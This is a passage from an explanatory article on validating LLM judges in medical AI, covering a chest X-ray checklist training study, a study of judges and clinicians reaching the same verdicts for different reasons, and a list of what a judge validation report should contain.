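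In one study, a vision-language model was trained to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a chest X-ray. A separate judge read the checklist and one sentence from a report, without the image, and decided whether the checklist supported the sentence. Training rewarded the vision-language model when this verdict agreed with a label taken from the radiologist's report. Before training, 59% of the checklists left out at least one finding.

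Eight judges differed widely in how they treated findings that the checklist didn't mention. Each assessed statements that such a finding was absent, all of them correct according to the labels. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of these statements and Phi-4-mini accepted 97%.

The researchers then measured the gain from training in two ways on the same saved checklists. In one version, the judges read each checklist as the model wrote it. In the other, a program put the findings in a fixed order and marked any the model had left out as absent. The table gives the gain in t − f, in percentage points.

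| | As written | Missing findings entered as absent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge used in training | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Independent medical judge | 7.0 | 3.1 |

The independent judge measured nearly twice as much improvement as the judge used in training with the original checklists, but only about half as much as that judge with the filled-in ones. Neither judge's own change between formats was large enough to rule out chance, but the two changes clearly differed, by 6.2 points (95% interval, 2.0 to 10.5).

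Entering missing findings as absent biased most judges toward accepting negative statements. With this correction, seven of the eight judges accepted at least 97% of the correct negative statements, but also at least 90% of the incorrect ones, where the label listed the finding as present. The labels all came from report text, so the study measures agreement with reports, not with a fresh reading of the X-rays.

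Retrieval systems also need a rule for findings that the retrieved passages don't mention. If three passages never mention an effusion, a judge should mark the claim "there is no effusion" as neither supported nor contradicted. The developer has to state this rule in the prompt and apply it in every comparison.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge and an expert can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a text-only study of judges that checked whether a chatbot's answer to a patient left out important information. When a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights, the clinician and the judge both marked the chatbot's answer as incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked a list of conditions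 that make exercise unsafe.

When both marked an answer as incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% of cases and were entirely different in 30.2%. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges in the study, also did the matching, so these percentages need checking too.

This matters if a developer uses the judge's explanation to correct the answer, because a rewriting program would add the list of conditions and still leave out the warning about falling weights. Similarly, a judge might accept a correct "small left effusion" only because a reference report mentions one, and its agreement with the radiologist would then be a coincidence.

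The judges were also poor at separating complete from incomplete answers, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.66 (0.5 is chance). Clinicians relying on the judges to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

Adding examples to the prompt sometimes helped less than it seemed to. With one scoring guide, GPT-5 Mini's F1 for finding incomplete answers rose from 0.76 to 0.83, but its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. It was flagging more answers without getting better at telling which ones were incomplete. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that this was true throughout, which is slightly too strong, because Llama 3.3-70B's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 with another guide. The larger of their two datasets also relied on GPT-4.1 to apply the clinicians' criteria, so its reference verdicts came partly from a model.

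### What a validation report should contain

A hospital deciding whether to trust a judge should be able to find the following in its validation report:

1. **The exact setup.** This includes the version of the judge, its full prompt and everything in its input. The report should state whether the judge receives the image or the gold answer, how it must treat reference reports, and what it should do about findings that the text doesn't mention.
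2. **The sample.** The report should state how many patients and answers it covers, how the developer chose them and which model wrote the answers. Measuring a false acceptance rate near 40% to within five points takes about 370 unsupported answers, and a rate near 10% takes about 140. Planted errors can help to reach these numbers, but real errors from the answering model need a separate result because they may be harder to catch.
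3. **The experts.** Readers need to know their specialty, whether they saw the image, whether they worked without the judge's verdicts, how often they agreed with one another and how the developer settled disagreements.
4. **The full table of verdicts.** Counts of right and wrong acceptances and rejections let anyone calculate kappa and both error rates. Separate tables for reference reports, documents and the patient's own record would show whether the judge accepts another patient's report as evidence, and separate results for important findings would show whether it misses one of them.
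5. **Reported and corrected support.** Both figures need an interval that accounts for several answers coming from the same patient.
6. **Tests with a known correct verdict.** The developer can swap the image for one with the opposite finding, exchange "left" and "right", or supply another patient's report as the only evidence. The judge should then reject the answer.
7. **A check of the reasons.** Experts should read a sample of the judge's explanations, including those for verdicts they agree with.
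8. **A plan for changes.** Li and colleagues recommend tracking versions and repeating the validation regularly, because models and medical guidelines change. They also suggest a silent trial, in which the judge runs on real cases but doctors don't see its verdicts. Radiologists could then check a random sample of the answers that it accepted and count how many were wrong.
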